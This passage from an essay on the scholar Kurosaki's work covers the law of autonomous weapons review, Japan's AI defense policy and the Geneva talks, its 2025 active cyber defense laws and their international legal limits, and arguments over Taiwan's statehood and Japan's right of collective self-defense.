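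He admits that such a duty is hard to derive from Article 36. A state could review a retrained system as a new weapon, which would work for a major update but hardly for software that changes every day. Kurosaki looks to other provisions of the Protocol and to customary law. He also cites his 2020 chapter in a Japanese collection on international law, which connects the duty of "constant care" with weapons review and criminal responsibility.

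The duty comes from Article 57, which requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. It is a sensible basis because, as Jensen notes, the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* agreed that in cyber operations the duty continues throughout the operation. But it applies to military operations, so it may not cover engineers who retrain the software between wars. It also does not oblige a state to disclose the results of a review, so the problem of secrecy Kurosaki had raised at West Point remains.

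Sari, whose reading of the US-Japan treaty Kurosaki had rejected in 2018, has since found firmer support for duties that continue after launch. Article 57 also requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete this verification before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari disagrees, because the duty concerns the particular person or object under attack. When an operator sends a drone to look for tanks, nobody yet knows which tank it will find, or whether what it finds will be a tank.

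Kurosaki divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and singling out the individual target. Humans and machines may share these parts in different ways. Nobody can judge proportionality until the target has been identified, because the judgment requires weighing the harm around that target.

Sari's analysis supports Kurosaki's view that a check before deployment is not enough, though it concerns individual attacks rather than the review of the weapon. It also suggests that the idea of a "fully autonomous" weapon is too simple, because even when the drone picks out the tank, a person has already told it to look for tanks. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will do only part of the work of selecting targets. If so, lawyers will mostly have to decide which parts of the judgment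 people must keep, and will seldom face Kurosaki's question of whether a machine can replace the commander entirely.

### Robots and chips

Kurosaki also worked on checkpoint and sentry robots with Teppei Tsujita and other engineers at the Academy. KAKEN lists a 2020 conference paper on how an automated checkpoint robot should move through a changing crowd, and one from 2021 on rules for operating sentry robots in line with the law of armed conflict. Both came out of Tsujita's project on preventing the misuse of open-source robot software, which ran from 2019 to 2022.

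Tsujita led another project at the Academy, on a system to give remote-controlled robots a better picture of their surroundings. In the 2022 article, Kurosaki calls it a first step toward the law he proposed in the Oxford chapter. The step is small because a human still controls the robot.

He ends the article with supply chains. A state can keep a weapon reliable only if it can go on developing the technology, he reasons, and for that it needs a steady supply of semiconductors and other materials. He therefore connects the subject to Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022. The act has four parts:

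- securing supplies of critical goods, such as chips and rare earths
- protecting core infrastructure
- joint public and private research on technologies such as AI and quantum computing
- keeping sensitive patent applications secret.

Kurosaki warns that such laws restrict business and research, and that subsidies for domestic production may conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Those rules contain an exception for national security, which a WTO panel first interpreted in 2019, in a dispute about goods in transit through Russia. The panel left states generally free to define their own essential security interests. Chips are loosely connected to lawful targeting, because an army needs the same chips for a drone whether or not it can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

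### Japan's policy and the Geneva talks

In 2022 the Japanese government said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that weapons with some autonomy could reduce human error and save labor. Kurosaki observed that this position left Japan free to develop such weapons within the law, and it still does.

Japan (2024) gave its views in a May 2024 working paper for a report by the UN Secretary-General. According to The Express Tribune's *Japan Rejects Development of Fully Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024), Japan holds that no country should ever use such weapons. It requires human involvement because only humans can be accountable. The government has thus accepted one of the main arguments for a ban, but only for weapons it had already said it would not build. In January 2025, Japan's disarmament delegation described the aim as a balance between humanitarian and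 security concerns.

The Ministry of Defense published a "Defense AI Vision" in late November 2026. The ministry plans to use AI more in radar and satellite analysis, cyber defense and logistics, with humans bearing "ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The document repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026).

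States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. In 2022 Kurosaki described the talks as deadlocked over how much human control to require and whether to write a binding treaty or a political document.

On November 21, 2026, the treaty's 128 parties agreed to start developing rules, with a deadline of 2028, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or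 limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but did not succeed. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result.

These talks would be an obvious place to add the continuous review that Kurosaki wants. Japan's *Working paper* (2025) supports developing rules in the Geneva expert group.

Kurosaki seems to have published nothing on autonomous weapons since the 2022 article. As of July 2025, KAKEN's record of his grant-funded work lists only work on cyber topics after 2022. The record is incomplete, since it omits the 2022 article, but his current grant, for 2022 to 2026, is on cyberspace and data governance.

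## Cyber defense, government advice and Taiwan, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021 Kurosaki has written mostly about decisions then facing Japan's government, such as whether it could lawfully break into a foreign server to stop a cyberattack or help defend Taiwan. According to his Lawfare biography, he also chairs a study group on international law in the Defense Ministry's policy bureau and has at times represented Japan as a legal adviser in negotiations on human rights and humanitarian law. He has also taken part in expert groups on global data governance and on "Data Free Flow with Trust", Japan's proposal to let data cross borders freely between countries that protect privacy and security, according to his own page. Neither biography dates these roles or names the negotiations.

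He is also the first-named author of 『防衛実務国際法』 (2021), a textbook on international law for defense practice.

### Ukraine and the General Assembly

Kurosaki's *The Russian Invasion of Ukraine and the Future International Legal Order* disputes the view, held by many people after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, that Russia's Security Council veto made the United Nations powerless. In 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly had adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council. The Assembly used this procedure in 2022, and on March 2 it condemned Russia's "aggression" by 141 votes to 5 and demanded a full withdrawal. It had not used the word "aggression" for the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Afghanistan, and its 2014 resolution on Crimea did not name Russia.

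Kurosaki thinks the vote matters because each state initially judges for itself whether it is acting in self-defense. If the Council cannot agree, an aggressor can go on calling its war defensive. He argues that the Assembly can now reject such a claim with authority. Its resolutions are only recommendations, as he admits, so the vote is more useful as evidence of how states understand the law than as a means of stopping an aggressor.

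He also examines Russia's legal case. Russia claimed to be defending itself against NATO's expansion, which was neither an armed attack nor, in his view, an imminent threat of one. It also claimed to be defending the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, which had asked for its help, but Kurosaki answers that they were not states. A contested theory called "remedial secession" might allow a people to break away from a government that commits genocide against it, but the International Court of Justice said in March 2022 that it had no evidence of the genocide Russia alleged. Recognizing the two republics was therefore an unlawful intervention in Ukraine.

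He then returns to the duties that a serious breach creates for all states, the subject of his work on impunity. He adds that states other than the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal steps meant to make a wrongdoer comply. He cites Article 48 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, but that article only allows those states to demand an end to the breach and reparation. In Article 54, the International Law Commission deliberately left open whether they may take countermeasures. The freezing of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 probably supports his view better than the text of the Articles does.

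### Active cyber defense becomes law

Kurosaki's 2021 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), "The Projection of Cyber Power by Australia and Japan", contrasts the two countries' doctrines and capabilities. Japan was then planning to disrupt an enemy's use of cyberspace if there were an armed attack. Its National Security Strategy of December 2022 went further and called for "active cyber defense" against serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack. The policy has three parts, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025): companies share information about attacks, the government uses communications data to find suspicious servers, and it enters and disables those servers, in advance if possible.

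An American operation that officials cited to the government's expert panel shows what the last part might involve. Hackers with suspected links to the Chinese government had infected old home and office routers in the United States to disguise where their traffic came from. Yamaguchi (2025) describes the FBI's response in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*. The FBI used one of the malware's own commands to find the infected routers and picked out those in the United States. It tested its deletion command on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models, to avoid damaging other files, and then removed the malware. It also blocked reinfection, though a router's owner could undo the block by restarting the device.

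The FBI acted under a warrant on American territory, whereas Japan will often have to act abroad. According to the National Cybersecurity Office, 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that Japan's police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses.

Kurosaki testified on the legislation before the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee on March 28, 2025. Katsunari Yoshioka of Yokohama National University and Nobushige Takamizawa of the University of Tokyo also testified, as did a fourth witness, who wrote *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF). Ten days earlier, the Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa had objected that the bill violated the secrecy of communications and could lead to preemptive cyberattacks that international law prohibits, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa criticizes bill on active cyber defense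 for violating Constitution* (2025).

The committee approved an amended bill on April 4, with support from the governing parties and the two largest opposition parties, according to Jiji Press' *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House Panel*. The full lower house passed it on April 8, and the Diet enacted the two laws on May 16. One amendment provides for a later review. Infrastructure companies had to register important computers and report intrusions from October 1, 2026, according to Watanabe (2026), *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応*.

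Under the new laws, the police may enter a server and delete malware if there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. The prime minister may order the Self-Defense Forces to join them when someone abroad launches a highly organized attack on important systems, but only if there is a high risk of serious harm to national or public safety, the forces' special skills or information are indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police agrees. An independent committee must approve each operation in advance, except in an emergency. If the server is abroad, officials must also consult the foreign minister first.

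### Whether entering a foreign server breaks a rule

Kurosaki (2023) set out the international side of the problem before the bill existed, in *The International Legal Framework for Japan's Active Cyber Defense*. He starts with three rules that an operation might break: the ban on the use of force, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and the duty to respect its sovereignty. He finds it hard to predict when Japan would break one of them, because that depends on the circumstances and on how other countries interpret the law.

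The ban on force is the strictest of the three. A state can sometimes excuse a breach of the other two, but Kurosaki points out that neither countermeasures nor necessity can excuse an illegal use of force. Self-defense could justify force, but only in response to an armed attack, and Japan designed active cyber defense for attacks below that level. Kurosaki concludes that Japan has to keep every operation below the level of a use of force.

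Most operations should meet this condition fairly easily. In the 2023 edition of his commentary on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which Yamaguchi cites, Kurosaki discusses Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. Deleting malware from a router is far less destructive, and the government told the Diet that it does not expect its operations to cause physical damage or loss of function.

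Disabling an attacker's server could cause a blackout by mistake if the server also runs part of a power grid. Austria has said that a cyber operation that cuts off most of a country's electricity for hours is a use of force. Shiokawa's objection is therefore partly right, because Japan cannot call these operations self-defense. But an operation that stays below the level of force is not a preemptive attack in the sense of the UN Charter.

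Sovereignty is harder, because governments disagree about what violates it. Yamaguchi collects their positions:

| Government | Position on cyber operations in another state's territory |
|---|---|
| Germany | Negligible effects do not violate sovereignty |
| Canada | The same; making someone reboot or reinstall an operating system is probably no violation |
| New Zealand | A state may take necessary measures with minimal destructive effects against malicious activity |
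| African Union | Unauthorized access by a state is a violation, however small the effect |
| China | Unauthorized penetration of a network can be a violation |
| Japan | Physical damage or loss of function in critical infrastructure can be a violation; its view on spying alone is unclear |

Japanese police might delete the same malware from one server in Toronto and another in Nairobi. Canada would probably see nothing illegal in this, but Kenya would if it followed the African Union's position. The example supports Kurosaki's point about unpredictability, which explains why he puts so much weight on possible excuses.

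### Countermeasures or necessity

He names two. The first is countermeasures, which Japan could take only against a state that had already breached international law. Suppose a criminal gang in one country attacks a Japanese hospital through a server rented in another. The gang's crime is not a breach by either state unless one of them directed it. Quite a few governments hold that a state must take reasonable steps against attacks it knows are coming from its territory, but what this duty of "due diligence" requires is still disputed.

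Kurosaki suggested in the 2023 article that the earlier breach might not have to involve cyber operations. Japan could perhaps rely on some other wrong by the state where the server is located. Yamaguchi takes up this suggestion as a way for Japan to act before malware has done any damage.

The suggestion fits the law of countermeasures, which does not require a state to answer a breach in kind. But a countermeasure must be proportionate to the earlier wrong and must aim to make the wrongdoer put it right. Deleting malware does little to make a state pay compensation for seizing a fishing boat, for example, so the earlier wrong could easily look like a pretext. The argument also fails if the server is in a country that has done Japan no wrong.

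Japan's two lines of argument are also in tension. If Japan says that deleting files on a foreign server is too minor to violate sovereignty, it will have trouble arguing that dormant malware on a Japanese server violates its own sovereignty, and without a violation it has no basis for countermeasures.

The second excuse, necessity, does not require any earlier breach. In the past, states have relied on it in emergencies such as oil spills. The government's expert panel said in November 2024 that it would probably be easier to use than countermeasures. Yamaguchi examines four of its conditions:

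1. The state must be protecting an essential interest, which would include keeping critical infrastructure running.
2. The danger must be grave and imminent. The Netherlands gives a complete loss of internet access as an example and says mere inconvenience is not enough. Malware whose trigger and effects nobody knows would probably not qualify, but malware that is in regular contact with the attacker's control server might.
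3. The operation must be the only way to avert the danger. If a software patch or blocking the traffic would work, Japan has to do that instead.
4. The state must not have contributed substantially to the danger, for example by leaving a well-known security flaw open.

Yamaguchi makes much the same argument as Kurosaki and is a little more confident in its conclusion. He advises the government to prepare response plans for different scenarios, test its tools beforehand, and publish some of its reasons afterwards. This would especially help with the third condition, because a plan that lists the milder options makes it easier to show later that none would have been enough.

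Another problem is that Japan's statute sets a lower threshold for action than international law does. The police may act to prevent serious damage to property, so they could probably enter a foreign server to stop a ransomware attack on a single manufacturer, but it would be hard to call one company's files an essential interest of the state. Consultation with the foreign minister is supposed to catch such cases, but whether it does will depend largely on how seriously officials take it. Harada (2025), in *能動的サイバー防御の地平*, still describes the law on active measures in another state's territory as unsettled.

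### Taiwan's claim to statehood

Kurosaki began writing about Taiwan in response to a proposal by David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues. In a piece that became the Council on Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Lawfare to Save Taiwan*, Scheffer suggested warning China that the United States would recognize Taiwan as a sovereign state if China invaded. Kurosaki (2023) replied in *Reformulating Taiwan's Statehood Claim* that American recognition would not make Taiwan a state.

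Under the usual test, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Most international lawyers now think recognition only confirms that an entity has met this test. Kurosaki argues that the deciding factor is the people's own claim to statehood. He thinks the Taiwanese probably count as a people with a right to self-determination. In surveys by a Taiwanese university, the share of respondents who identify only as Taiwanese rose from 17.6% in 1992 to 63.7% in 2022.

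Kurosaki sees Taiwan's constitution as the obstacle, because it still includes the mainland in the territory of the "Republic of China". The government in Taipei does not control the mainland, so it fails the test for the state it officially claims to be, and it does not officially claim to be a smaller state limited to the territory it governs. To escape what he calls the "one China" trap, Taiwan would have to limit its legal claim to the territory it controls, ideally by declaring independence. He warns that declaring independence too early could give China an excuse to invade, and that waiting until after an invasion would be too late to deter it.

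According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025), however, Taiwan's foreign ministry has clearly taken the position that the Republic of China and the People's Republic are two independent states. Kurosaki (2026), in *Could Divided-State Status Support Japan's Direct Defense of Taiwan?*, accepts that Taiwan's leaders have said similar things. But when two presidents did so, in 1999 and 2002, officials played down their statements within days. President Lai Ching-te's remark in 2025 that Taiwan is "of course" a country still stands, though no law or constitutional change supports it. In a 2008 referendum, 94% of voters backed applying to join the UN under the name Taiwan, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

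Kurosaki's test is demanding, since international law usually lets a president or foreign minister speak for a state without a constitutional amendment. China can also keep Taiwan from meeting the test by threatening war if Taiwan declares independence. Kurosaki admits that the path he recommends would be extremely tough, but he does not treat the threat as a reason to relax the requirement.

### Defending Taiwan or defending American forces

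The question became urgent for Japan on November 7, 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Diet that a Taiwan crisis involving warships and force could be a survival-threatening situation, the trigger for collective self-defense under the 2015 legislation. In the essay of August 31, 2026, Kurosaki points out that her remark covers both a Chinese attack on American forces that come to help Taiwan and an attack on Taiwan alone.

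In the second case, the Nicaragua judgment would require Japan to have a request from the victim state, and Taiwan cannot make one if it is not a state. Kurosaki had used the same requirement to reject Russia's claim that it was defending Donetsk and Luhansk. He is right to apply it to Japan too, because if Japan were allowed an exception for Taiwan, it would be hard to refuse one to the next government that wants to "defend" a breakaway region.

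Japan's doctrine seems to contain a way around this. In 2015 Foreign Minister Fumio Kishida told the Diet that the states Japan may help include "unrecognized states" and "divided states". When a lawmaker asked whether that meant Taiwan, Kishida declined to answer. The first category is easily explained by North Korea, which is a UN member and plainly a state, though Japan has never recognized it.

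"Divided state" is a Cold War label for Germany, Korea, Vietnam and China, where rival governments each claimed the whole nation. Kurosaki finds that the label has no legal effect of its own, following James Crawford, whose book on the creation of states is a standard work. Both Germanys and both Koreas counted as states because they met the ordinary criteria.

He then builds the best case he can for the idea. When North Korea crossed the 38th parallel in 1950, the Security Council called it an "armed attack" and recommended that UN members help the South, without first deciding whether either side was a state. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must not use force to violate international lines of demarcation, such as armistice lines. Together, these precedents suggest that crossing such a line could be an armed attack, and that others might help the side under attack even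 if its statehood was uncertain. A Japanese official had told the Diet something similar in 1966.

Kurosaki finds three weaknesses in the argument. In 1950 the Council did not rely on the right of self-defense. The 1970 declaration does not determine who may use force when someone crosses a line. It also protects only lines that rest on an international agreement binding the state concerned, and no such agreement covers the Taiwan Strait. The United States drew the strait's median line on its own in 1955, and China has never accepted it as binding. Kurosaki does not rule the argument out completely, but he considers it too fragile a basis for going to war.

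He concludes that Japan's soundest legal option is to defend American forces that come to Taiwan's aid, because the United States is certainly a state. He adds in his last sentence that this assumes the intervention is lawful and that the attack on American forces gives the United States a right of self-defense.

Zheng Zhihua, a scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had attacked that assumption five months earlier in *False premise of 'collective self-defense'* (2026). Zheng argues that Taiwan belongs to China and so cannot be a victim state. On this view, American forces that intervened without the Security Council's approval would be interfering in China's internal affairs and could not claim to be victims either. Zheng also argues that an alliance cannot create a right to use force that the Charter does not give, and that Japan would be responsible for assisting an illegal act.

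Zheng's claim about Taiwan's status is open to challenge because it relies partly on General Assembly Resolution 2758 of 1971, which decided who represents China at the UN and does not mention Taiwan. Zheng is right that an alliance creates no right to use force, but Kurosaki does not claim that it does. Zheng's argument about American forces is stronger, though it depends on who attacks first. If China opened an invasion by bombing Guam, the United States would be the victim of an armed attack whatever Taiwan's status. If American warships fired first on a Chinese invasion fleet, China could claim to be defending itself when it fired back. Japan's right to help would then depend on whether the Americans had a lawful reason to intervene, most obviously a request from Taiwan.
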